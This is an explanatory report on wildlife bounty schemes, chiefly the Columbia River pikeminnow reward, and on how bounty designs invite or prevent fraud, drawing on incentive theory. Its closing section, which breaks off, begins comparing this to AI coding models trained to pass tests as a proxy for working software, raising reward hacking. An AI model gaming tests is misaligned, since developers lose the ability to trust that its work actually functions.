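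The commission kept the total budget at $500,000. In South Dakota Game, Fish and Parks' *GFP Commission Modifies Bounty Program* (2026), Robling said the new coyote bounty would help protect calves, lambs and fawns. By the time the coyote bounty closed on 1 July, 573 people had handed in 4,097 tails for $122,910, well below the $300,000 cap, according to the department's July *Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026). Officials gave the commission the number of tails, the share of young participants and the three counties with the most claims, but no figures for calves, lambs or fawns. At the same meeting, a Rapid City resident asked the department to study whether the bounty was affecting the number of coyotes.

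## The northern pikeminnow reward on the Columbia River

The northern pikeminnow is a native fish of the Columbia and Snake rivers in the northwestern United States, and it eats young salmon on their way to the sea. Since the early 1990s, anglers have been able to claim a reward for catching the larger ones, and they have handed in more than 5.9 million. Biologists estimate the share of the population that anglers remove by releasing tagged pikeminnow and counting how many anglers hand in. Brill, Chambliss and colleagues (2026) put that share at 11.6% for 2025 in *Report on the Predation Index, Predator Control Fisheries, and Program Evaluation*.

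### Why the aim is to remove only some of the fish

Dams have turned much of the lower Columbia into a chain of reservoirs. Young salmon that pass through a dam can come out injured or disoriented, and predators gather below to eat them. In the 1980s biologists studied four species of predatory fish in the reservoir behind John Day Dam and found that pikeminnow ate more young salmon than the other three combined. This research came before the reward, whereas Alaska paid for trout tails for nearly two decades before anyone studied the trout's diet on a large scale.

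Large pikeminnow eat more young salmon than small ones. In 1990 the biologists Rieman and Beamesderfer predicted that catching 10 to 20% of the larger fish every year could cut predation by up to half. Predation can fall by a larger percentage than anglers catch each year because the losses accumulate. If anglers take 15% a year, a pikeminnow has an 85% chance of escaping them for one year but only a 44% chance for five, so fewer fish live long enough to grow large.

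The scheme's first report, Bonneville Power Administration (1990), included a study of whether commercial and bounty fisheries were feasible. Officials also tried long lines and trap nets, but these cost too much or worked only in a few places. Anglers ended up removing most of the fish. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife says the power administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the dams, pays for the scheme to offset some of the harm the dams do to salmon.

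The people who run the scheme call it a "sport reward fishery" rather than a bounty. "A bounty is when you are trying to exterminate a species," their spokesman Russell Porter told the Sun Journal (2006). The scheme works like other bounties, but its aim is limited. Anglers can meet the target even if they leave more than four-fifths of the pikeminnow in the river, whereas every sow that hunters left alive at Fort Benning set back eradication.

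Despite the programme's limited aim, Jeremy FiveCrows of the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission objected to encouraging people to catch one native species over another, Oregon's public broadcaster reported (OPB, 2021).

### From the river to the cheque

Anglers register each day before fishing, either at a station or through a phone app. In 2025 there were 21 stations, mostly at boat ramps and parks, and technicians staffed each one for 1.5 to 5.5 hours a day. Anglers can fish the Columbia from its mouth to just below Priest Rapids Dam and the Snake up to just below Hells Canyon Dam, including backwaters and the first 400 feet of any tributary.

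Each fish must be at least nine inches long (11 inches until 2000). The angler has to hand it in fresh on the same day, as Wired2Fish's *Angler Makes $159K Catching Minnows* explains. They must return to the station where they registered. A technician there confirms the species, asks where the angler fished and scans each fish for a tag. The technician then clips the tail, or cuts the fish open if it has a tag inside, so that nobody can claim for it again. The angler posts a voucher to the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission, which sends the money.

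The first reward, in 1990, was probably $1, according to *Pikeminnow reward program reaches age 25* (Thomas, 2015). In 1995 the scheme began paying more per fish to people who caught more. The rate was $3 a fish, rising to $4 after 100 fish and $5 after 400, according to Landers's *Anglers Are Cashing In On Bounty Aimed At Protecting Salmon*. Since 2022 it has been $6 for each of the first 25 fish in a season, $8 for each of the next 175 and $10 for every fish after that.

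In 2025 the commission paid $159,310 to the top angler, who caught 15,715 pikeminnow in 153 days of fishing. At those rates the catch was worth $156,700. Thirteen of the fish carried internal tags worth $200 each, which added $2,600, and a $10 promotional coupon would account for the rest.

Most participants earn little or nothing. Of the 1,501 people who registered in 2025, 885 never handed in an eligible fish, while the 113 who each caught more than 200 supplied 91% of the total. Brill and colleagues want the scheme to focus on keeping these skilled anglers. The rising rate helps keep them, but it also gives people a reason to pool their catches. Two anglers with 200 fish each would earn $3,100 between them, but $3,550 if one of them claimed for all 400. Daily registration and interviews make pooling harder but don't rule it out.

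### Fish from other lakes

A fresh, whole fish avoids the main weaknesses of a tail as proof of a kill. Farming pikeminnow would also be a poor business, because they take about five years to reach 240 millimetres (about nine and a half inches). But a whole fish doesn't show where it was caught.

Eric Winther, who heads Washington's part of the scheme, told OPB that many people in the early years expected to make their fortunes but found the fishing hard. He said some then found they could catch plenty of pikeminnow in a lake outside the area, and "that's really where ... fraud kind of came in". His remark includes no names, quantities or penalties, so the use of outside fish to claim rewards is treated here as alleged.

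Winther said that later checks had made fraud less of a problem. If a newcomer arrives with a lot of fish, a biologist may interview them and visit the place where they fish. Scanning can also expose a fish that researchers tagged outside the area, but most fish in outside lakes presumably carry no tag. The commission can cancel vouchers if anglers break the rules. In 2025 it paid for 99.1% of the fish that technicians had accepted, so cancelled vouchers covered fewer than 1%, but this doesn't count fraud that nobody noticed.

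A separate fish bounty in Idaho did lead to a conviction. Lake Pend Oreille's managers paid $15 for each rainbow trout head, and a 44-year-old angler handed in 443 of them, worth $6,645. Investigators found that the heads came from a coastal variety that doesn't live in the lake. He pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, 6abc reported. This kind of examination works only when the outside fish are recognisably different, and a pikeminnow from a lake near the Columbia may look just like one from the river.

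### How tags show the share removed

Anglers handed in 150,456 eligible pikeminnow in 2025. That number alone doesn't show whether they removed half the population or a hundredth of it. Biologists use tags to find out:

1. In spring, staff from Oregon's wildlife department stun fish with an electric current, inject a small electronic tag into each pikeminnow and release it.
2. Anglers catch a mixture of tagged and untagged fish.
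3. Technicians from Washington scan every eligible fish that anglers hand in.
4. The Oregon biologists compare the number of tags returned with the number they put in the river.

Suppose biologists tag 1,000 fish and anglers return 150 of the tags. If tagged fish are as easy to catch as the rest, anglers removed about 15% of the population. The biologists also have to allow for fish that lose their tags or die before the season begins. If 100 do, 900 tagged fish remain, and the estimate rises to 150 out of 900, or 16.7%.

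Importing fish can't inflate this estimate. If somebody hands in 20,000 fish from an outside lake, the scheme could lose $200,000, but the number of tags returned is still 150. An angler who catches a tagged fish and keeps it at home makes the removal rate look too low. The biologists assume that nobody does this, which is fairly safe because a fish with only an internal tag earns an extra $200 and one with a visible external tag earns $500.

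Some people have questioned why anyone would catch a pest and put it back. In The Chronicle's *Managers Defend Columbia River Pikeminnow Releases for Reward Program*, Steve Williams, who managed the scheme for the commission, said the $500 was partly an incentive, "but we want those tags back". Oregon used to give each fish an internal and an external tag, so a fish with only an internal tag had evidently lost its external one. Oregon stopped using external tags in 2022 to help more tagged fish survive. Washington still attaches a few as a promotion.

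The real numbers are smaller than those in the example. Oregon tagged only 324 fish in 2025, and 69 of them (21%) came back that year. Because so few fish are tagged each year, the biologists also use fish tagged in earlier years. In 2025, 147 fish with Oregon's internal tags came back, including one tagged in April 2012.

Using older tags requires an estimate of how many fish have survived. Suppose anglers catch 150 of the 1,000 tagged fish in the first year and half of the other 850 then die naturally. That leaves 425 for the second year. If anglers take 15% again, about 64 more tags will come back. The statistical model uses many years of returns to estimate the survival and catch rates that best explain them.

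The model's estimate of the 2025 removal rate is 14.4% for fish of all eligible sizes (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 17%) and 11.6% for the larger fish, roughly 11 inches and up (9.1 to 14.6%). The 10 to 20% target applies to the larger fish, so the scheme probably met it narrowly.

The true rate for the whole area may be lower, because the tagged fish may have been more likely than other pikeminnow to meet an angler. Since 2024, Oregon has tagged fish only below Bonneville Dam, in the reservoir above it and in whichever other part of the two rivers it is surveying that year, and it has concentrated on spots with plenty of pikeminnow. The two stretches around Bonneville Dam supplied 87% of the anglers' catch in 2025, and nobody tagged fish in the Snake that year. On the other hand, Oregon tagged some fish after the season had opened, which gave anglers less time to catch them.

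The reward also doesn't favour larger fish, which matter most. Anglers are paid as much for a nine-inch pikeminnow as for one twice as long. The fish they caught in 2025 averaged 275 millimetres, while a crew employed to fish at two of the dams caught 3,125 that averaged 368. The crew may have caught bigger fish because of where it fished, but a payment that rose with length would at least give anglers a reason to look for big ones.

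### Adjusting the season

Officials use the tag returns to decide when to end the season. In 2025 the removal rate looked likely to finish near the bottom of the target range, so they kept some stations open until 12 October instead of 30 September. They had also opened three stations early, in April. The extra weeks brought in 17,376 fish and about an eighth of the internal tags. Without them, the removal rate for larger fish would have been roughly 10%. Officials extended the season again in 2026 at one station, Boyer Park on the Snake River, according to Pullman Radio's *Northern Pikeminnow Reward Fishery Season Extended At Boyer Park On Snake River* (2026).

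The budget also limits the scheme. In 2024 the $1.7 million fund ran out five days before the season was due to end, the scheme's first early closure, according to Sports Illustrated's *Angler Earns 164000 Dollars in 5 Months 2024 Pikeminnow Fishing Season*. South Dakota's money also ran out early, but its officials had no estimate of what share of the raccoons they had paid for.

### From fish removed to salmon saved

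The removal rate is a better proxy than a count of dead fish, but it doesn't measure salmon numbers, which the sponsor wants to increase. Oregon's biologists use a second model to estimate how much predation on young salmon has fallen. The model starts with the size distribution of pikeminnow before the scheme. For each year, it subtracts the fish that anglers caught and those that died naturally, and moves the survivors up to the next size. It then multiplies the number of fish of each size by the number of young salmon a fish of that size eats per day and by the number of days in the season. Dividing the total by the 1990 total gives the remaining predation as a fraction of its 1990 level.

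| Result | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pikeminnow handed in, 2025 | 150,456 | Technicians' count |
| Share of larger pikeminnow removed, 2025 | 11.6% (9.1–14.6%) | Statistical estimate from tag returns |
| Fall in predation by pikeminnow, 2026 | 25% (11–38%) | Model using the removal rate and older data |
| Fall in predation by all fish | No estimate | Nobody has a comparable model for walleye |
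| Additional adult salmon | No estimate | Too many other influences |

The 25% is a model estimate based on feeding rates from 1990 to 1996, so it doesn't measure what pikeminnow eat today. The Moscow-Pullman Daily News (2025) reported that the scheme had cut pikeminnow predation by "up to 40%". That is slightly above the top of the range for 2026, and it matches the reduction that, according to Brill and colleagues, researchers in the early studies thought possible.

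### Bass and walleye

The model also assumes that no other predator eats the salmon that pikeminnow would have eaten. Suppose pikeminnow once ate 100 young salmon in a stretch of river and other fish ate 25. Pikeminnow now eat 75, but the other fish have multiplied and eat 50. The total is still 125, but the model would estimate a 25% reduction.

Something like this may have happened in the two reservoirs that Oregon surveyed in spring 2025, behind The Dalles and John Day dams. Biologists using electric current caught 1,144 smallmouth bass, 150 walleye and 13 pikeminnow. Pikeminnow were fairly common there in the early 1990s, but they declined during the first decade of the reward and stayed scarce. Bass and walleye, neither of which is native to the river, have increased in most parts of both reservoirs.

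The biologists examined the stomachs of 12 of the pikeminnow and found no fish. In the John Day reservoir, 30% of the walleye had eaten salmon or steelhead trout, a close relative. Brill and colleagues conclude that bass and walleye now probably eat more young salmon in these reservoirs than pikeminnow do. They warn that removing pikeminnow will not achieve its purpose if other predators cancel out the benefit.

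It is less clear that the reward caused the change. Removing pikeminnow may have left more food for bass and walleye, which would then have eaten some of the salmon that the scheme saved. But water temperature and slower flow also affect both species. If bass and walleye would have multiplied anyway, the scheme still helps, because the salmon would otherwise face more pikeminnow as well. Bass may even have helped to reduce the pikeminnow. The reward has covered the whole area since 1991, so there is no stretch without it for comparison.

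The survey also provides little information about the places where most of the reward money goes. Anglers took about seven-eighths of their 2025 catch from the two stretches around Bonneville Dam, where pikeminnow are evidently still common. The fish still eat salmon there too. Technicians found 40 tags from young salmon and steelhead inside pikeminnow caught by anglers, 25 of them in fish from the Bonneville reservoir.

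Nobody has shown that the scheme has increased the number of adult salmon returning from the sea. Brill and colleagues don't judge it by adult returns, because river conditions, ocean conditions and deaths at the dams also affect them. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife calls the scheme successful and cites the millions of pikeminnow removed, but that figure counts the fish the scheme paid for and doesn't measure the effect on salmon.

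The survival of young salmon through a single reservoir would be a more useful measure. Researchers already tag young salmon in the basin, so they could compare survival in a reservoir where the reward continued with survival in one where it stopped. The test would take several years because pikeminnow numbers would need time to recover. If the reward does work, pikeminnow would eat more young salmon in the reservoir where it stopped.

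## Which design features prevented gaming and which invited it

False claims were documented or measured in only two of the schemes compared below, Maine's bounty on seal noses and Alaska's bounty on trout tails. Both paid for a small body part from which a clerk could learn little about the animal. In the table, "none reported" means that no accusation is known, which doesn't prove that the claims were honest.

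| Scheme | Proof | Payment | Verification | Cap | Endpoint measured? | Gaming and evidence grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras snakes, from 1872 | Snake | 2 annas, then 1 | Not known | None known | Snakebite deaths, unreliably | Breeding: rumoured | No clear change in deaths |
| Bangalore cobras, 1873 | Cobra, usually alive | 8 annas, then 3 | Expert inspection | None | No | None reported | Cost forced a price cut |
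| Pennsylvania hawks and owls, 1885 | Head | 50 cents | Official who earned a fee per claim | None | No | Wrong species: alleged | Probably harmed farmers |
| Massachusetts seals, 1888–1908 | Tail | $1, then $3 | Town official | None | No | Importing, counterfeiting: alleged | Probably fewer seals |
| Maine seals, 1891–1905 | Nose | 50 cents, then $1 | Town official | None | No | Counterfeiting: documented | Probably fewer seals |
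| California coyotes, 1891–95 | Scalp with ears and nose | $5 | Oath, count, burning | None | No | Importing: alleged | $475,100 in claims |
| British Columbia predators, 1890s | Skull | Not known | Museum curator | Not known | Not known | None reported | Unknown |
| Nebraska wolves and coyotes, to 1901 | Scalp | Up to $4 | County clerk | None | No | Farming, reused scalps: alleged | About $25,000 in unpaid claims |
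| Hanoi rats, 1902 | Tail | About 1 cent | Clerks' count | None known | Plague cases, but not live rats | Tail-cutting, importing, farming: alleged | Plague in 1903, cause unclear |
| Massachusetts seals, 1919–62 | Whole skin and nose | $2, then $5 | Town clerk | None | No | None reported | Few claims after 1941 |
| Alaska Dolly Varden, 1920–41 | Tail | 2.5 to 5 cents | Little or none | None known | No large study until 1939 | Wrong species: measured | Paid for dead young salmon |
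| England's coypu, to 1989 | None | Salary plus a bonus for eradication | Ministry experts | Maximum bonus | Animals left | None reported | Eradicated |
| Columbia pikeminnow, from 1990 | Whole fresh fish | Now $6 to $10 | Registration, inspection, tag scan | Yearly budget | Share of fish removed, but not salmon saved | Importing: alleged | Probably met its removal target in 2025 |
| Louisiana nutria, from 2002 | Tail | $4 to $6 | Counts, recounts, maps | None | Damaged marsh | Claims for live nutria: alleged | Damage down 95% by 2025 |
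| Fort Benning pigs, 2007–08 | Tail | $25, then $40 | Hunter's form | None | Live pigs | False locations: alleged | More pigs in one survey area |
| Victoria foxes, from 2011 | Scalp | Now A$14 | Staff inspection, declaration | None known | No | None reported | Effect unknown |
| South Dakota nest predators, 2019–25 | Tail | $10 ($5 in 2020) | Affidavit | $500,000 ($250,000 in 2020) | No | None reported | Effect unknown |

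### Why the table can't give a fraud rate

These schemes are in the table because somebody wrote about them. Nearly every American state or territory offered bounties at some time between the 1700s and the 1900s, according to *Predator Bounties in Western Canada Cause Animal Suffering and Compromise Wildlife Conservation*. Most of those bounties have never been studied in detail.

Records include only the gaming that somebody noticed, so better checks can make a scheme look worse. Suppose one county receives 1,000 false claims and catches 1% of them, while another receives 100 and catches 30%. The first county will record 10 frauds and the second will record 30, although the first received ten times as many false claims.

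Uneventful successes are also easy to miss. If a county bought 40 wolf scalps, lost its last wolves and ended the bounty, a newspaper would have had little to report, whereas a wolf farm makes a more entertaining story.

Later writers can add to the bias. Hassall & Associates call fraud "synonymous with all bounty systems" and say the evidence is well documented, but they rely heavily on conversations with officials and on a 1990 review by Maxwell Smith. They call the review seminal and list it in their references as a university study project. Smith may well have been right, but repeating his conclusions doesn't add evidence.

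The study of New England's seal bounties came closest to avoiding these problems, because its researchers searched the accounts of two whole states instead of starting with a scandal. But its share of suspect claims isn't a fraud rate, because the researchers relied on newspapers to identify suspect claims. A better method would be to choose counties at random and read every claim in their books.

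### A model of hunting and cheating

A bounty may stop working as pests become scarce, because each one costs more to catch. Suppose a county pays a bounty of $5, and catching one animal costs $1,000 divided by the number left. With 1,000 animals in the county, a catch costs $1 in time, fuel and ammunition. With 100 left, it costs $10, which is more than the bounty.

A false or farmed claim costs $4, including the expected punishment, however many animals are left. For example, a fake tail might cost 50 cents to make and carry a 5% chance of a $70 penalty, which adds $3.50 on average.

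| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Profit from a real claim | Profit from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | $4 | $1 |
| 500 | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| 250 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| 200 | $5 | $0 | $1 |
| 100 | $10 | –$5 | $1 |

Below 250 animals, farming or faking pays better than hunting, so anyone with time for only one will stop hunting. Below 200, hunters lose money on every catch, but false claims still earn $1 each. The county keeps paying for dead animals while the number of live ones stays the same or rises.

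If stricter checks double the chance that a false claim is detected to 10%, making one costs $7.50 on average and nobody has a reason to do it. But 200 animals remain alive, because the checks don't make them any easier to catch.

A higher bounty lowers the population at which hunters stop, which is $1,000 divided by the bounty. They stop at 100 animals if the county pays $10 and at 50 if it pays $20. Catching the last animal would cost $1,000. But at a $10 bounty, a false claim that costs $7.50 becomes profitable again, so the county has to strengthen its checks as it raises the bounty.

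Raising the bounty without better checks may achieve nothing. If a false claim costs $4, people who have to choose between hunting and cheating will switch from hunting to cheating at 250 animals whether the bounty is $5 or $50, because the higher bounty makes both more profitable by the same amount.

Hassall & Associates doubt that a bounty can be high enough to make people hunt but too low to attract fraud. In the model, such a bounty exists if the county can tolerate enough surviving pests. If it accepts 400, the last catch costs $2.50, and any bounty between $2.50 and $4 will cover that without making fraud profitable. If it wants only 200 left, it must pay $5, and fraud will be profitable unless a false claim costs more than that.

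In their 2017 presentation *Invasive Species*, Pasko and Goldberg, biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, warn that people may establish new populations of a pest in order to profit from it. They also advise managers to adjust a scheme as catches become harder, and call the difficulty of catching the last animals the "tyranny of small numbers". Their 2014 review of harvest incentives, which include bounties, prizes and support for commercial fishing, found such incentives appropriate for certain species and regions, according to Eat the Invaders' *Harvest the Invaders* (2014).

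The model leaves out breeding. If the 200 survivors multiply to 300 every year, hunters will kill 100 and the county will pay $500 each year indefinitely, without reducing the population below 200.

It also assumes that hunters care only about the payment. A farmer who saves $5 in crops by killing an animal gains $10 from each catch, and will continue until 100 are left. Other people want the pest to survive. Hassall & Associates cite estimates that Australia's feral pigs caused $50 million to $80 million in damage but also supported a $15 million meat trade and a $15 million hunting industry. In a study of nature-based recreation, Jungers concluded that one bounty on an invasive species underperformed because it failed to overcome such competing incentives.

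### How well the model fits

The model could explain why South Australia received fewer dingo scalps after cutting its bounty from $6 to $4 than it had when the bounty was $2. In the model, hunters who are paid $6 a scalp continue until 167 animals are left, while those paid $4 stop at 250. After a successful year at $6, a cut to $4 would therefore stop the hunting until the population recovered. But a stockpile of scalps would explain the figures equally well.

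It also explains why cheating may be unattractive when pests are plentiful. One person in Louisiana handed in an average of 478 nutria tails a day, which suggests that catching a nutria cost far less than the $6 payment. The same reasoning makes it less likely that Nebraska had wolf farms. Hunters in neighbouring Kansas brought in about 19,000 coyotes a year for $1 each, so few people in Nebraska probably needed to feed captive ones for months.

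Fraud can occur even when seals are plentiful. Portland's counterfeiters could cut many noses from one hide. If a fake nose cost 10 cents, including the risk of punishment, faking would pay better than hunting whenever there were fewer than 10,000 seals. In 1919 Massachusetts began requiring the whole skin, which made a false claim cost about as much as obtaining another seal.

The model doesn't fit California because it treats the county as closed. Coyotes brought in from Nevada were genuine kills, but the cost of catching them depended on how many there were in Nevada. Importing can therefore continue long after local hunting has stopped being profitable.

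The model fails more seriously in Alaska and Pennsylvania, where many claimants probably didn't know that they had killed the wrong species, because a larger fine won't deter somebody who thinks a young salmon is a trout. It also fails at Fort Benning, where pig numbers increased while hunters were still finding plenty to shoot. Births, pigs moving in from outside and food supply mattered more there than the cost of the last catch.

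### Checking the proof

There is moderate evidence that better proof prevents counterfeiting. No one seems to have counterfeited a whole skin, skull or fresh fish in the schemes that required them. But no scheme changed only the proof it required, and there are no reports of counterfeit tails in South Dakota either, even though checks there are weak.

Alaska provides the strongest evidence of what can happen without inspection. When someone examined tails submitted for the bounty, most were from fish the bounty did not cover. Rejecting those tails would have protected young salmon only if people had then stopped catching the salmon.

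There is little evidence that any routine check prevents importing. Officials on the Columbia say that visiting suspicious anglers has reduced fraud, but they have published no before-and-after figures.

A new proof requirement can also encourage hoarding. A regional authority in Queensland matched the state's wild dog bounty for five months. To prevent fraud, it asked for the left foreleg as well as the usual scalp. After the offer ended, landholders handed in few scalps. They were keeping skins with all four legs attached in case another temporary offer required a different leg, according to Smith's account in Hassall & Associates.

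Checks also cost money. For a bounty on pigs too small for the meat trade, Hassall & Associates put the cost of staffing and running the collection system at A$43.85 a pig, before any payment to the hunter. A sponsor could easily spend more preventing a false claim than the claim would have cost.

### Setting the price

Higher payments usually bring in more claims. South Dakota bought about twice as many tails at $10 as at $5. When Queensland's sugar industry raised its pig bounty from $2 to $4, claims rose from 175 to more than 300 a year. That scheme still caught less than 5% of the local pigs, according to the industry official whom Hassall & Associates consulted.

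It is much less certain that a higher price increases the proportion of false claims. That is reasonable to expect, since a larger payment rewards cheating as well as hunting, but the evidence is mostly allegation. The official's belief that many of Queensland's pigs were imported doesn't show that the proportion rose, because there is no figure from before the price increase.

A sponsor could save money by raising the bounty only as pests become scarce. In the model, if nothing breeds, reducing 1,000 animals to 100 costs $9,000 at a flat $10 each, but $5,000 at $5 each for the first 800 and $10 each for the next 100. However, hunters who expect the increase have a reason to store their proofs until the bounty rises.

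Hassall & Associates simulated a scheme of this kind with a starting population of 1,000 pests. Payments rose from $2 when there were 701 to 1,000 animals to $22.50 when there were 100 or fewer. In one version, hunters removed 35% of the population every year, and five animals remained after 20 years. But Hassall & Associates assumed the 35% rate, so the simulation couldn't test whether the payments would persuade people to hunt that hard. They also assumed there was no fraud.

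Paying by the hour can keep people searching when catches are rare. Anderson (2026), in *Incentive-Based Invasive Species Control*, found that a 10% increase in hourly pay increased search effort by about 20%, mainly among people who were already taking part. The study's theory also predicts that hourly pay matters more where payments per catch are a weak incentive. A sponsor who pays by the hour can worry less about counterfeit tails but has to check that people are really searching.

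A programme could also pay only for extra kills. Hassall & Associates propose giving each commercial kangaroo harvester a baseline from past records, then paying a bounty for each kill above it. This would avoid much of the kind of waste seen at Fort Benning. But if the baseline changed every year, a harvester who knew this might kill fewer kangaroos this year to earn more bounties later.

### Caps and uniform rules

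Account books provide good evidence that a cap limits spending if the offer ends once the cap is reached, as in Texas, but not if hunters can keep earning bounties afterwards, as in Montana.

There is no evidence that capping total spending makes the remaining claims more honest. A limit on each claimant might, because it restricts what one cheat can earn. South Dakota's limit of $590 per household would make a raccoon farm unprofitable if the pens and feed cost $1,000, but it would do little to stop a family from claiming bounties on roadkill.

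Uniform rules remove some obvious opportunities. If Nevada had matched California's coyote bounty, nobody would have gained by moving a scalp across the border.

The evidence for uniform rules is weaker than the evidence for caps. The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from New England, where bounty claims in Massachusetts rose after Maine ended its seal bounty. But some of the extra tails may have been counterfeit, and Massachusetts hunters may also have killed more seals.

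Uniform rules also don't stop people from bringing in animals from outside the area they cover. The Columbia reward offers the same rates in Washington and Oregon, but people could still collect money for fish caught in lakes outside the eligible waters. Extending a bounty to every possible source might remove the incentive to cheat this way, but the sponsor would then pay for animals that were doing no harm.

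### Measuring the endpoint

In a letter to federal officials, the US government's Invasive Species Advisory Committee (ISAC 2014) recommended writing a management plan with goals before offering a harvest incentive. In its white paper on these incentives (ISAC), the committee advises against them without a strong commitment to measurable goals and methods that can achieve a lasting reduction.

Measuring the endpoint lets a sponsor discover that the payments aren't working, whether because of fraud or for some other reason, but it doesn't stop people from making false claims. Louisiana raised its nutria payment in response to marsh surveys, and officials on the Columbia River extended a fishing season in response to tag returns.

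These two cases are good evidence that measurement can change decisions, but only limited evidence that those decisions improved the final outcomes. Louisiana's harvest rose only slightly after the price increase. At Fort Benning, careful surveys of live pigs didn't make the bounty succeed.

A tail count also can't show whether hunters have removed enough animals. Pasko and Goldberg say that controlling lionfish requires removing 27 to 65% of them each year, depending on the population, while garlic mustard, an invasive plant, requires 85 to 95%. Whether ten thousand kills is enough therefore depends on the species and the size of its population.

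Even good outcome data can leave a lot of uncertainty. *Economic incentives contribute little to reducing agricultural damage from invasive non‐native species* (Mameno, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared 171 municipalities in Hokkaido, northern Japan, some of which paid people to capture raccoons. The researchers weighted the data so that the non-paying municipalities resembled the paying ones in farming, traps and previous raccoon catches. They estimated that payments increased captures by about 61 raccoons per municipality, but found no statistically significant effect on crop damage.

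The title claims more than the results support. The central estimate was that payments reduced damage by 0.194 yen per unit of farmland. Damage in the paying municipalities averaged 0.241 yen, so this would mean they lost about 45% less than they would have without payments. The margin of error included both a larger reduction and a small increase. The study also covered only one year of damage, so it could have missed a benefit that took longer to appear.

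Counting a pest population can cost more than paying the bounties. In the Hassall & Associates simulation that left five pests, counting cost $5,000 a year, or $105,000 in total, while the bounties cost $9,198. A small scheme may not justify an annual survey on that scale. Maryland gathered some useful information about the snakehead, an invasive fish, more cheaply by offering anglers who reported a catch the chance to win a prize in a lottery. Their reports helped officials assess how far the fish had spread.

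### Paying for what can be counted

Economists have a general explanation for why a payment that works on one task can damage the overall result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort, t, among several tasks. The effort costs the worker C(t) and benefits the employer by B(t). The employer can't observe effort directly, only measures of it, μ(t), with some random error. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each measure. The best contract maximises

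B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

given that the worker will choose whatever effort maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The final term is the cost of making the worker bear risk. It depends on how much the worker dislikes risk (r) and how much the measures vary by chance (Σ).

Holmstrom and Milgrom then suppose that the tasks compete for the worker's attention, so raising the payment for one draws effort away from the others. Their example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the lower the best payment for the measured one. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured accurately.

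A bounty hunter has competing tasks too. Tails are easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether the hunter went to the field with the most damage or left a breeding female alive. A higher payment per tail encourages people to collect tails wherever they are easiest to get, as Utah's coyote hunters did in the desert.

Some of the better results came from people who weren't paid per animal, including Phillip Island's fox-baiting team and the trappers who removed whole groups of pigs. They also used better methods, so the wage may explain little of their success. A fixed wage works only if people will do the job without a payment for each animal, or if somebody supervises them. It is impractical for recruiting thousands of occasional hunters.

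Under the theory, tasks that are easy to measure should also go to different people from tasks that are hard to measure. On the Columbia, anglers catch the fish and biologists estimate what share of the population has been removed. Pennsylvania instead paid the same officials a fee per claim to both process and check the heads. A salary would have removed their incentive to approve false claims, such as those for chicken heads.

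Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the task they want. Victoria's ban on trading fox scalps is one such restriction, but it is useful only if the state can catch people who break it.

### Should the endpoint set each payment?

A programme can avoid a misleading proxy by paying for the outcome it wants. Mameno and colleagues recommend rewarding people for reducing crop damage instead of capturing raccoons, although their study didn't test such a scheme. Alternatively, a programme can keep paying for animals and measure the outcome to decide whether to change the price, move the hunting or stop.

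*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes two properties of performance measures that help explain the choice. Distortion is the mismatch between actions that improve the measure and actions that improve the result. Risk is variation that the worker can't control. Paying for raccoon tails involves a lot of distortion, because the hunter earns $10 per tail whether or not the raccoon lived near a nest. It involves little risk, because the hunter knows what each tail will earn. Paying for the number of adult salmon that return to the Columbia would involve much less distortion but far more risk, because an angler could catch thousands of pikeminnow and earn nothing if conditions at sea were bad.

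The reward would also be hard to divide. If the marsh recovers along a bayou where 20 people trapped nutria, a survey can't show how much each person contributed. Equal shares would tempt people to let the others do the work.

Paying for reduced damage could create new ways to game a programme. If Louisiana landowners were paid for every damaged acre that disappeared from the state's total, they could be rewarded when their marsh turned into open water. Farmers paid for lower crop damage could exaggerate the first year's damage.

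Keeping individual bounty payments separate from the survey that measures results protects the survey data from gaming. On the Columbia River, for example, paying for fish brought in from elsewhere wastes money but doesn't inflate the estimated removal rate.

If the payment is the same everywhere, hunters will keep going where animals are easy to catch, however carefully the sponsor studies the results. The sponsor has to use what it learns to change the prices or rules, as Utah did with its coyote bounty, and this takes time.

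England's coypu campaign is the best case for paying for eradication itself. Success would end the trappers' jobs, so the government offered them a bonus of up to three times their annual salary if they finished within a set time. In the model, a $5 bounty would never have covered the cost of catching the last coypu, but a large bonus for reaching zero could have.

Eradicating the coypu was an unusually suitable endpoint for a bonus because the animals lived in a limited area, the trappers worked as an organised team, and government experts judged whether they had succeeded. Still, John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, told Parliament in January 1989 that nobody could be certain the wild coypu was extinct (Hansard 1989). Cold winters had also helped, so the trappers owed part of their bonus to luck. Hassall & Associates warn that a similar scheme might tempt people to release the pest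 somewhere new.

Queensland has used another narrow form of payment, offering $100 to $500 for a particular wild dog that was attacking livestock. This is closer to paying for livestock protection than a bounty on every dog, since the state pays to remove the animal causing the damage. But somebody has to identify the right dog and confirm that the hunter killed it. Hassall & Associates think the affected farmers should hire a specialist instead.

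In a large public bounty, there is a stronger case for using the endpoint, such as pest damage, to guide decisions than to set each payment. Individual hunters can't control the weather or what other hunters do, and few sponsors can measure damage accurately enough to pay by it. An endpoint bonus is better suited to a small team whose result somebody else can check.

Using the endpoint only for decisions moves some of the temptation to officials. A department whose budget depends on its bounty may prefer a favourable survey or no survey. South Dakota stopped its annual roadside count of young pheasants after 2019, the year its bounty began. Fort Benning's pig counts are more credible because university biologists had designed them for other research and didn't need the bounty to succeed.

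## Where AI training has failed in the same ways

Developers often train a coding model by giving it programming tasks and rewarding it when its program passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the endpoint, which is software that works. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the process into tasks, tools, recorded attempts, rewards and a training algorithm.

As of June 2026 the algorithm was usually one called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the rest of the group:

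advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

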